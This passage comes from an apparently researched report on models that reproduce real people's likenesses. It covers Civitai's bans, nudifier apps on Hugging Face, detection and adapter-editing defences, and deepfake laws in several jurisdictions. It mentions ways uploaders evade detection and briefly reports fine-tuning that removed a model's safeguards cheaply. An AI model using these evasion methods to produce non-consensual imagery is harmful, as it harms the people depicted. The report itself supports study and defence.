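On some requests for real people, Civitai displayed a notice that allowed only work-safe pictures and non-commercial use, and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6 percent of the 299 work-safe requests but only 58.3 percent of the 24 adult ones, where the person depicted could be harmed more. With so few adult requests, each one changes the adult percentage by about four points.

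Four requesters said the pictures were of themselves or their spouse. One said this only after other users questioned the request. Civitai gave the supposed spouse no way to confirm the claim.

Publicly visible payments were small. Rewards across the whole marketplace averaged between $5 and $6, although comments suggest that some users also paid each other privately. Makers of the models in the census by Hawkins and colleagues had earned only about $1,500 in tips altogether. Many makers probably had other motives, and Civitai offered them status through a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, a feature that Wagner and Cetinic criticise.

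In August 2024, Civitai banned bounties for real people. Requests continued, and Ghosh and colleagues could still find some on the site when they wrote their paper.

### From partial rules to a full ban

For most of its history, Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models of them. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, because a likeness model could stay on the site as long as its sample pictures weren't sexual. Users could then download it, combine it at home with a second model that depicted a sex act, and post the results elsewhere. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a filter on Civitai's own image generator that blocked prompts combining a celebrity's name with sexual terms, but the filter had no effect on downloaded models.

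Civitai seems to have enforced its rules on children better. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company also said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. But a strict rule is not enough by itself. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, and the researchers still found almost 200 likeness models there in December 2024.

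Payment companies brought about the larger change. In spring 2025, their pressure led Civitai to stop users from earning money with real-person content and to make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site's card processor cut it off anyway, and card payments stopped on 23 May.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image of a real person. The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, and included work-safe content. Civitai described it as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also mentioned new laws in the United States and the European Union. It gave itself until the end of the week to complete the removal.

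The ban applied regardless of consent, so Civitai no longer had to judge whether a requester's spouse had really agreed. But people could no longer share models of their own faces. A company that has to satisfy a bank within days has little reason to build a system for checking consent when it can delete all models of real people.

Many users moved their models to a competitor, Tensor.Art. In July, that site "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Civitai also became unavailable in Britain that month.

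Other users had organised an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban took effect. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, published by 404 Media, reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The commentary site Transformer pointed out in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that Hugging Face executives had publicly called for an end to deepfake pornography. Kamachee and colleagues later found a separate website that archived Civitai's models specifically to avoid moderation.

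Civitai regained card payments by splitting its site in two. In October 2025, it announced that a separate, work-safe version would accept cards, while the original would remain "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). The payment companies had pushed Civitai to remove the likeness models, but they had not ended its trade in other adult content.

### What was still available in 2026

The detailed counts of likeness models all predate the ban. The count by Hawkins and colleagues ends in December 2024, and those in the other two studies end in January 2025. The most detailed 2026 research on a sharing site covers a different product, the apps that Hugging Face calls Spaces. These let visitors run a model in a browser, so anyone can upload a photo and have it edited without installing anything.

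For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular apps for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these had any check on their output, and none checked the user's request or photo. The researchers then asked the nine models behind the leading photo-editing apps to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did.

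For the third test, they published their own photo-editing apps, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, and 6.7 percent concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent of all requests showed a recognisable public figure.

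Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 percent a lower bound for such apps, because they hadn't advertised theirs for sexual use. But the figure could also be too high, because every user received an error and some may have reworded a request and tried again. The researchers deliberately kept no data linking requests to the same person. They also couldn't tell how many of the photos showed real people.

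US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan took up the findings in a letter of 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), asking Hugging Face how many apps it had found and removed. She cited press reports that the company had admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site.

A site can find dangerous apps by testing each app, without scanning every output. In an August update to the project's web page, AI Forensics described a prototype it had run on Hugging Face, which tests apps automatically and picks out those that can make non-consensual intimate images. This answers part of the company's objection, but an app's owner could change the code after the app passes, so the site would have to repeat the test.

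### How a site can recognise a likeness model

To enforce a ban on likeness models, a site has to find them among hundreds of thousands of adapters. The easiest method is to search names, tags and descriptions. Wagner and Cetinic had to convert disguised spellings back into ordinary letters before they could read many of the names, and a site could do the same. It could also read the training captions that some adapter files contain. But an uploader can leave out the captions and give the file any name, and software that looks for famous names would miss a private person's.

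Sample pictures are a second clue, because a site can use face recognition to compare them with a collection of known faces. In *Facial Recognition*, a post on Civitai's feedback board, a user wrote that the site moderated images using both such software and human judgement. The user complained that this moderation missed less well-known people, especially outside English-speaking countries, and that moderators sometimes dismissed reports because they didn't recognise the face. An uploader can also avoid the face recognition check by posting samples that show something else.

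The site can instead generate its own samples. It loads the adapter into the right base model, requests n portraits with varied descriptions, u_1 to u_n, and averages the face-recognition similarity over all pairs:

average similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ sim(u_i, u_j), for all i < j

If portraits made with the adapter resemble one another much more than portraits made with the base model alone, the adapter has probably learned one particular face. This test works even for people who aren't on any list. To identify the person, the site then compares the face with photos of known people or with a photo from someone who has complained.

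Maiberg (2025) writes in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that automated systems could not detect models of people who aren't well-known celebrities. Generating test images could in principle show that such a model produces a single face, but not that the face belongs to a real person, because people also train adapters on invented characters to make them look the same in every picture. It also couldn't show whether a real person had consented. The test may also fail if the uploader withholds the word that brings up the face.

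Testing all 221,304 adapters that Wagner and Cetinic found on Civitai would cost about $11,000 if each test took one minute on a data-centre card that rents for three dollars an hour. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost, as they are in the screening of fine-tuning jobs, and they make up a larger share of flags as a ban succeeds. Suppose again that a test detects 90 percent of adapters that depict real people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. About 76 percent of flags would be correct if 15 percent of adapters depicted real people, as on Civitai before the ban, but only 15 percent of flags would be correct if only 1 percent did.

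Sites can detect copies of models they have already identified faster by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files always have the same hash. One site could share the hashes of banned models with others, which could then block exact copies without running them. People can already do something similar with intimate images through StopNCII, a service that Wagner and Cetinic recommend, which sends hashes of the images to participating platforms so they can block copies.

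An ordinary hash no longer matches if anything in the file changes, even the description stored with the weights. A site can still match files after small changes by comparing the weights themselves. An adapter's effect on each matrix depends on the product of its two tables, B and A, so two files with nearly the same product BA will behave alike even if their tables look different. Comparing these products would catch a re-upload under a new name, but not a new adapter trained on the same photos or one merged into a complete model.

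### Editing an adapter before people share it

Some people want to publish a model of themselves without letting strangers use it for pornography. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the sharing site edit the adapter before release so that it no longer works with a chosen concept, such as nudity. To do this, the site needs the adapter but not the owner's photos.

Let ΔW be the adapter's original correction to one of the base model's matrices, W, and ΔŴ the edited correction. The vectors c_t and c represent the forbidden concept and a harmless alternative. In simplified form, the method looks for the ΔŴ that minimises

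‖c_t(W + ΔŴ) − c(W + ΔW)‖² + η‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖²

The first term makes the edited model respond to the forbidden word as the original responded to the harmless one. The second keeps the edited adapter close to the original so that it still does its ordinary job, and η sets the balance between the two terms. A user could get around a block on one word with a synonym, so the method also includes related words from a language model. It also accounts for small changes to the weights. Finally, it compresses ΔŴ back into a pair of small tables like the original B and A.

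Each edit took about 14 seconds, so a single data-centre card could process all 33,804 flagged adapters on Civitai in five and a half days. Chen and colleagues tested removing nudity from two drawing-style adapters, each with three base models. Scores from a nudity detector fell from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. In a further test, the score stayed at 0.08 or lower when the researchers combined an edited adapter with others, including one that changes how much clothing people wear.

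These results are weaker evidence about likeness models. The two portrait adapters in the main tests depicted a cat and a politician, and the researchers tested those two by removing blood rather than nudity. They also report success with a celebrity adapter from Civitai but give no figures.

The edit leaves the face intact, so it doesn't prevent fake clothed images of the person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could generate pictures with the edited adapter and train a new, unrestricted one on them. They also assume that the attacker has never had the original adapter, so the method can't protect models that people have already downloaded. Someone who trains a model to abuse an ex-partner won't ask for the edit, but a site could apply it to every portrait adapter as a condition of sharing.

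### What the bans achieved

The clearest effect is that the models disappeared from Civitai. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the new policy and expected it to remove all 35,000 models in the census. Maiberg searched the site a few days after the announcement and found that such models were gone. Civitai acted sooner than the archivists expected, and one said "many thousands" of models could no longer be saved.

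The number of models that reappeared on Hugging Face, more than 5,000, is also fairly well established. That is about 15 percent of the total in the census, but the real share was probably lower because users had been adding over 2,000 models a month shortly before the ban. Most of the collection didn't reappear there in public, at least in the first months. But users had already downloaded the models in the census almost 15 million times, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face can delete those copies.

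There is much less evidence about how the ban affected abuse. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that it would "significantly hamper" the making of non-consensual pornography, at least temporarily. It cited messages from a Telegram channel where people made such images, including one from a prolific member who wrote that the removals "really affect me". Maiberg, the journalist who wrote the article, also thought the ban was unlikely to slow these people for long, because they could upload their models elsewhere. Maiberg had followed these groups since 2023, but did not base either prediction on a count of images made before and after the ban.

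An earlier case supports the more pessimistic view. In February 2018, Reddit closed a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers where users swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. Ding and colleagues report that many of these users moved to a dedicated website, which became the largest community of its kind. The models banned in 2025 were harder to rehost because Tensor.Art came under the same financial pressure within two months. Payment companies can put pressure on several sites at once, but they have less influence over a free archive that doesn't take card payments.

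If the use of likeness models fell after the bans, the fall would be hard to attribute to them, because tools that need only one photo improved over the same period. People use those tools mostly on targets who aren't famous, so bans on sharing likeness models mainly protect people with an audience. They do little for a student whose classmate can use one of these tools in a browser with a single photo of them.

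## Laws that cover making the model

A sharing site can delete an adapter from its own servers, but only a law can forbid someone to train one at home, and most deepfake laws do not. Someone who wants fake sexual pictures of an ex-partner might train an adapter, keep it, pass it on, generate images with it and share the images. Lawmakers first regulated the last of these steps, sharing the images, and have only recently begun to regulate the tools.

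In the table below, a tool is anything that produces the images, from a phone app to an adapter file.

| Jurisdiction and subject | Sharing an image | Creating an image | Making or adapting a tool | Possessing a tool | Supplying a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, sexual images of adults | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom, child abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in force by late August 2026 | Yes, but not in force by late August 2026 | Yes, but not in force by late August 2026 |
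| EU AI Act, sexual images | No | Yes, except in personal use | Only when the maker releases it or puts it into service | No | Yes, if it is a complete system |
| EU data-protection law, any identifiable person | Yes | Yes, except in purely personal use | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |
| United States, federal law, sexual images of adults | Yes | No | No | No | No |
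| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, any face or voice | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| China, any face or voice | Yes | Yes | Mainly companies | Mainly companies | Services must prompt users to get consent |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal, any realistic imitation | Yes | No | No | No | No |

### Britain's offences for images and tools

Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also made it an offence to create one, from 6 February 2026. The new offence applies to someone who intentionally creates an image that looks like a photo or film of a real adult in an intimate state, if the adult doesn't consent and the creator doesn't reasonably believe that they do. In deciding whether the belief was reasonable, the court considers any steps the creator took to find out whether the adult consented. Proving a reasonable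 excuse is a defence. The penalty is a fine, a short prison sentence or both.

The same Act makes it an offence to ask for such an image, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the person being asked is. A customer who offers a reward for a nude picture of a neighbour therefore commits an offence by posting the offer. But most of the paid requests involving real people on Civitai were for adapters, and the Act's wording may not cover a request for a tool that makes images.

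The offence of creating an image probably does not cover an adapter, although the Act's definition of "image" includes stored data that can be converted into one. An adapter holds no particular picture, and the output depends on the base model, the request and the starting noise. Parliament also passed separate offences for tools a year later, which suggests that it did not think the existing law covered them.

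For images of adults, the tool offence is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" for use in creating intimate images or facilitating their creation. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which includes an adapter file. The maximum sentence is three years.

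The prosecution only has to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker produced the thing for that use. It doesn't have to prove what the maker had in mind. Someone who publishes an adapter with explicit sample pictures will have trouble arguing that it is a portrait tool. An adapter trained on a colleague's ordinary photos is harder to classify because it produces only a face. Since the offence includes "facilitating", this adapter could still count if the maker planned to combine it with a second one that draws naked bodies. The prosecution would need evidence of that plan, such as messages or other files on the computer.

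Consent matters only through a defence, which requires the defendant to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the thing to make intimate images without the subject's consent. An adult performer who trains an adapter on their own body and keeps it private should be able to prove this easily. A company that releases a general image model with only a licence term against abuse might not be able to, if a court first decided that the model was for use as a generator.

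Section 99 doesn't cover possession, so someone who downloads a finished adapter of an ex-partner and keeps it commits no offence under this section. Generating an intimate image with it would be a crime under the 2025 Act. Merging the download with another adapter might count as adapting a thing under section 99.

A sharing site that stores a user's file is exempt if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly once it knew. A specific complaint about a particular adapter could therefore end the site's exemption. The offence also covers British nationals and British companies that act abroad, and directors who agree to a company's offence can also be guilty.

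Parliament went further for child abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The section defines "thing" the same way, so adapter files count here too. The prosecution has to show that someone made or adapted the thing for creating these images or facilitating their creation, and there is no "reasonable person" test.

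A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. Someone who received one without asking for it has a defence to possession if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, and the government can let approved organisations hold generators for testing.

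The government had likeness models in mind. Its factsheet on child sexual abuse material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May, describes offenders who train ready-made models on abuse images or on "the likeness of a specific child" and sell the results. It cites a web page that the Internet Watch Foundation found, which linked to models of 128 named victims. The government also promises in the factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. That promise explains its aim, but the section contains no general exemption for developers, so they still depend on the wording about what a thing is for.

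In late August 2026, section 72 and the matching sections for Northern Ireland and Scotland in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* were still not in force. Creating, possessing and distributing the images themselves was already illegal throughout the UK.

### The European Union's ban on systems

The European Union regulates tools as products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two practices to those prohibited by the EU's 2024 AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

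The ban on releasing a system applies if the system's purpose is to make the forbidden material, as with a nudifier app. It also applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, account for foreseeable misuse, and include a way to correct misuse that people observe or report.

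The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give examples of measures a provider can take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, looking for signs of abuse and responding to complaints. The measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse. If a system is meant to make consensual sexual images of real people, its provider should distribute it in a way that makes it possible to collect and prove consent reliably.

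Point (ba) does not cover realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures that users made with Grok, even though they made them to humiliate people.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. For a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum would be €140,000. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep nudifier apps off their services.

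The ban acts earlier than the EU's rules on illegal content. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise those rules for taking effect only after the harm and relying on victims to find the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such material. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. For another 22, they found "gateway" pages that placed links to AI tools next to the politician's portrait or biography. The researchers want the ban to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

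### Open weights and adapters under the AI Act

An adapter file fits the British wording much better than the EU wording. The EU bans cover AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. A photo-editing app on Hugging Face is therefore a system, but a file of weights by itself probably isn't.

The Next Web argues that bans on nudifier apps leave the underlying models online for the next app to use. This seems largely right for files of weights in the EU. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* ("The EU now regulates what AI may create"), also finds it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. But Alexandersson would treat someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, or makes an adapter, to undress people as the provider of a system. The AI Act's general exemption for free and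 open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so an open licence is no defence.

Even a complete system falls under the ban on release only if the maker places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A company that gives away an app to attract customers clearly meets this definition, but a hobbyist who uploads an adapter unconnected to any business may not.

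What developers of base models must do depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Suppose an image model can't draw naked bodies until the user adds a downloaded adapter. Adding it takes minutes and little skill, which suggests that the change is insignificant, but unlike rewording a request, it changes the model's weights. If regulators call it insignificant, anyone who releases a system built on an open model will have to guard against adapters, and no published safeguard reliably withstands fine-tuning. If they call it significant, a developer could comply even if thousands of people use the same popular adapter to make its system draw naked bodies.

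*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, was written before lawmakers agreed on the text. It asked them not to hold open-source providers who take suitable precautions liable when others misuse a system or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The final version partly meets this request. Providers must plan for foreseeable tricks, but when someone gets around the safeguards, the corrections the law expects depend on how the provider released the system. This gives some protection to a developer that can't recall published weights. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so regulators may still clarify the rules.

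Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, and someone who modifies one can take on some of the developer's duties. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

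Training a likeness adapter takes far less computation than that. The Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^22. In the earlier estimate, training an adapter on one face took about 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP, about 460,000 times less. The Commission may use other thresholds, and *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article, proposes a hybrid test to separate substantial modifications from insubstantial ones. But the amount of computation has little to do with the harm to the person whose face the adapter copies, so a rule about likeness models would have to depend on what the maker trained the model to do.

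### Personal use

The new ban probably doesn't apply to every private individual who creates intimate images of others with AI, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The AI Act imposes duties on "deployers", which it defines to exclude people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A separate clause repeats the exclusion for individuals. The 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex amended other parts of the two articles containing these passages but left the passages unchanged.

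A court could decide that the exclusion does not cover making a sexual image of another person without consent, and especially sending it to others, because this is not purely personal. A regulator could also treat someone who trains an adapter and sets up a complete system at home as the system's provider, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The exclusion would not protect a provider, since it mentions only deployers. This reading would bring home training within the ban, but it stretches a law that mainly regulates products, and nobody has yet tested it in court.

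National criminal law doesn't depend on the AI Act's definitions, and the Act leaves member states free to punish the same conduct. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives them until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce or alter sexual images of a person without consent and then make them public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Because the offence requires publication, a country that does only the minimum will still have no offence for someone who makes the images and keeps them.

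### American laws on sharing and supply

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with the EU, which sets no fixed deadline. The American act doesn't cover training a model, or creating an image of an adult and keeping it to oneself.

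Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's name, photograph, voice and likeness, although musicians were its main supporters. It covers more than sexual images. It allows lawsuits over unauthorised use and against anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without authorisation.

An adapter trained on one singer fits this test well, because it has hardly any other function. A general voice-cloning service is a harder case, because it reproduces whatever voice the customer uploads and the company can argue that its main function is to clone voices with permission. The test therefore separates likeness models from general tools better than a limit on computation would. But it applies only when somebody distributes the tool or makes it available, so a fan who trains the same adapter and doesn't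 share it is outside that part of the Act.

The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. It would cover products and services designed primarily to make unauthorised digital replicas of specifically identified people. That wording suits adapters even better, since their makers choose the person before training starts. Like the Tennessee law, the bill concerns supply to others rather than private training. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

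Besides the Tennessee and Arkansas laws that Ding and colleagues compare, states have passed laws on AI tools for making sexual images. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Because the law covers development, it can apply before anyone has used the tool. But "sole intent" is hard to prove, since a defendant can point to some harmless picture made with the same system. A California law that took effect at the same time allows lawsuits against companies that keep providing services to deepfake pornography businesses after receiving evidence of what those businesses do.

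### Consent rules in China and Denmark

China requires consent whether or not the image is sexual. Under rules that took effect in January 2023, a company that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to inform the person they are editing and get that person's separate consent. Getting the consent is left to the user, so a dishonest user can click through the prompt. The rules apply to online services and don't cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

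The Chinese Civil Code is broader. It forbids making, using or publishing a person's portrait without consent, with some exceptions, and gives voices similar protection. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied it to companies that had used a voice actor's recordings to build a synthetic voice. The actor had made the recordings for another purpose and had never agreed to the AI version. The court ordered two of the companies to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, and held that owning the copyright in a recording did not give them the right to clone the speaker's voice. The case concerned a commercial product, so it doesn't settle whether a private adapter that nobody has used would infringe the actor's rights.

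In July 2025, Denmark's government published a proposal to add a right of this kind to copyright law. People could object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. The proposal makes exceptions for satire and parody. It covers sharing with the public, so a person would have no claim over a model that stays on its maker's computer.

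### Data-protection law and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more stages than any other law in the table. Photos, recordings and messages are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. Collecting them, training on them and storing the result all count as processing, which requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override.

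The finished model can be personal data too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice can't count as anonymous. Someone who finds that a company holds an adapter of their voice can therefore ask the company to delete the adapter as well as the recordings.

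The stricter rules for biometric data are of limited use against likeness models. They apply when somebody processes physical characteristics to identify a person uniquely, as face-recognition systems do. A likeness model reproduces a face instead, and an ordinary photo isn't automatically biometric data. A company that checks for consent by comparing a customer's selfie with the uploaded photos is more clearly within these rules than a user who trains an adapter on the same photos. Illinois's biometric privacy law applies to individuals as well as companies, but it is similarly limited because it covers scans of facial geometry and excludes photographs.

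The main exemption in the GDPR is for individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". It lets people keep address books and family albums without legal duties, and it probably also protects someone who trains a model on a neighbour's photos and shows nobody the results. The EU's highest court ruled in 2003 that the exemption doesn't cover publication to an unlimited audience, in a case about a Swedish church volunteer who wrote about colleagues on a website. Uploading the model to a public site would therefore end the protection, but it is less clear whether sending it to three friends would.

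The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means, so a business that sells hosted fine-tuning has to comply with the GDPR even if its customer is exempt. Regulators outside the EU are also focusing on organisations. Digital Watch's *EDPS and regulators unite to address misuse of AI imagery across jurisdictions* reports that data-protection authorities from 61 jurisdictions issued a joint statement warning about realistic AI images of people who had not consented. The statement also reminded organisations that they have legal duties when they build or use systems that generate such images.

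### Likeness models without sexual content

Suppose someone in England trains an adapter on a colleague's holiday photos, makes pictures of the colleague fully clothed, and keeps everything at home. The pictures aren't intimate images, and the adapter isn't an intimate-image generator. British data-protection law exempts household use. The colleague has no obvious legal claim until the person does something more, such as using the pictures for harassment or defamation.

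The same is true in most of the other jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of image and voice generators to mark the output as artificial and professional users to disclose deepfakes, but neither rule requires the subject's consent. In Italy, it is a crime to circulate deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of a person without consent if this causes unjust harm. In Tennessee, the colleague could sue over the distribution of the adapter, but not over its training. China's ban on making portraits without consent comes closest to covering the private pictures, but a file that produces portraits is not clearly a portrait.

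Fraud is an exception because England's Fraud Act 2006 already makes it an offence to make, supply or possess an article for use in fraud, and its definition of "article" includes programs and electronic data. Someone who clones a manager's voice to request a bank transfer may therefore commit an offence before making the call. The Act can cover this without a special rule about AI because the offence depends on the maker's purpose. But it doesn't apply if the maker hasn't decided what to do with the clone, or wants it for a cruel purpose other than fraud.

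Text has even less protection, because the ELVIS Act and the Danish proposal cover faces and voices but not writing style. Copyright may restrict the copying of a novelist's books for training, but it doesn't protect style either, and the copyright owner isn't always the person whose style the model learns. A model can also be trained on someone's text to profile them without imitating them. If an employer in the EU trains a model on an employee's messages to predict whether they will resign, the GDPR applies to both the training and the prediction, but if a jealous partner does the same at home, the household exemption probably applies. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses, so a private individual there is even freer to do this.

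Lawmakers have reasons to treat sexual images differently. A realistic sexual image of someone who hasn't agreed to it is almost never justified, so a ban catches few people with good motives. The EU regulation justifies the limits its new bans place on free expression partly on the grounds that the bans are narrow. A general requirement of consent before training would need exceptions for satirists, film-makers and journalists, who have legitimate reasons to depict people who haven't consented, and for people who want to hear a dead grandparent's voice again.

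## Whether a ban on the training itself can be enforced

Britain's new offences depend on what a model is for. A simpler rule would forbid training a model on an identifiable person without their consent, whatever the purpose. To enforce it, police would have to discover training that often happens on a home computer, then prove who did it and whose face the model copies.

### Far below every threshold

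Regulators that track AI training usually do so by the amount of computation it uses. The European Commission sets a rough minimum of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. Training an adapter for one face takes about 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a millionth of the lowest of these thresholds.

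| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Face adapters that would add up to it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1.4 million |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 140 million |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 | 1.4 billion |

A fast consumer graphics card that trains an adapter in 12 to 24 minutes would need 32 to 63 years to reach the lowest of these figures. The rules also rely on developers to count and report their own computation, which someone secretly copying a neighbour's face is unlikely to do.

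Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because ordinary use of a computer involves as much work. To draw one picture of the same size in 30 steps, the 12-billion-parameter image model needs about

12,000,000,000 parameters × 1,500 tokens × 2 × 30 steps ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP

Training the adapter takes about as much computation as generating 67 images. A limit of 10^17 FLOP would apply to anyone who ran a graphics card at full speed for half an hour.

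Gomes proposes building supervision into the chips. A chip could produce a signed record of the training it had done, and regulators could cap the computation available for work without such a record. This might help with large training runs in data centres. But a cap low enough to stop a face adapter would also stop people from generating pictures, and a record of how much computation a chip has done doesn't show whose photos it processed. To find that out, the chip would have to inspect its owner's files. Gomes also acknowledges that older hardware is a problem, and the graphics cards already in people's homes can't produce these records.

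Gomes finds the same gap in the rules on language models. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Regulation based on computation covers the companies that build base models but does little to restrict people who adapt them.

### Where the training leaves traces

The training itself may be invisible from outside, but people often do something before or after it that leaves a record.

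| Activity | What the record may show | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted training | The account, the uploaded photos, the time and the finished model | The company that sells the service | Training at home |
| Payment | The customer, the amount and the date | Banks, card companies and the seller | Free tools and private deals |
| Commission | The request, the person targeted and the maker who fulfilled it | The marketplace | Requests in closed groups |
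| Upload | The account, the file and its sample pictures | The sharing site | Adapters that the maker keeps |
| Conversation | Requests for help, boasts and pictures sent to others | Social networks and the people who received them | Makers who tell nobody |
| Storage | Source photos, adapters, training logs and outputs | The owner, until police seize the device | Deleted or well-encrypted files |

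Makers' conversations may help investigators, because many makers need advice. Ding and colleagues describe communities of up to 100,000 members where experienced users help newcomers with datasets and software. Investigators can join an open forum or ask its operator for records. Kamachee and colleagues report that in early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected to an international community, with hundreds of members, devoted to AI-made child abuse images.

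An American prosecution shows how a case can start from a user's messages. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the government's allegations. In October 2023, Instagram's parent company reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images and explained how he had made them. Investigators linked the account to a man with a background in AI, obtained a search warrant, and examined his laptop and phones. They allege that he had installed an image model and added components that let it draw genitals.

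The police had a reason to search because the user allegedly sent the pictures to someone. If he had kept them on the laptop, the company would have had nothing to report. Police are also less likely to get such a report when the victim is an adult, because the American law that requires online services to report apparent child abuse images doesn't require them to report fake nudes of adults.

### What an adapter file can prove

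If police find an adapter on a seized computer, they may first want to know whom it depicts. An examiner can check this as a sharing site would, by generating portraits and comparing them with photos of the suspected target. Some training programs also store captions, folder names, the number of training pictures and the time training started in the file, though anyone can delete these details. Without them, the examiner may have to guess the base model and the word that brings up the face.

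A close match between the portraits and the alleged victim supports the claim that the adapter depicts that person, but portraits of a lookalike could also match closely. The examiner would do better to compare the portraits with several similar-looking people as well.

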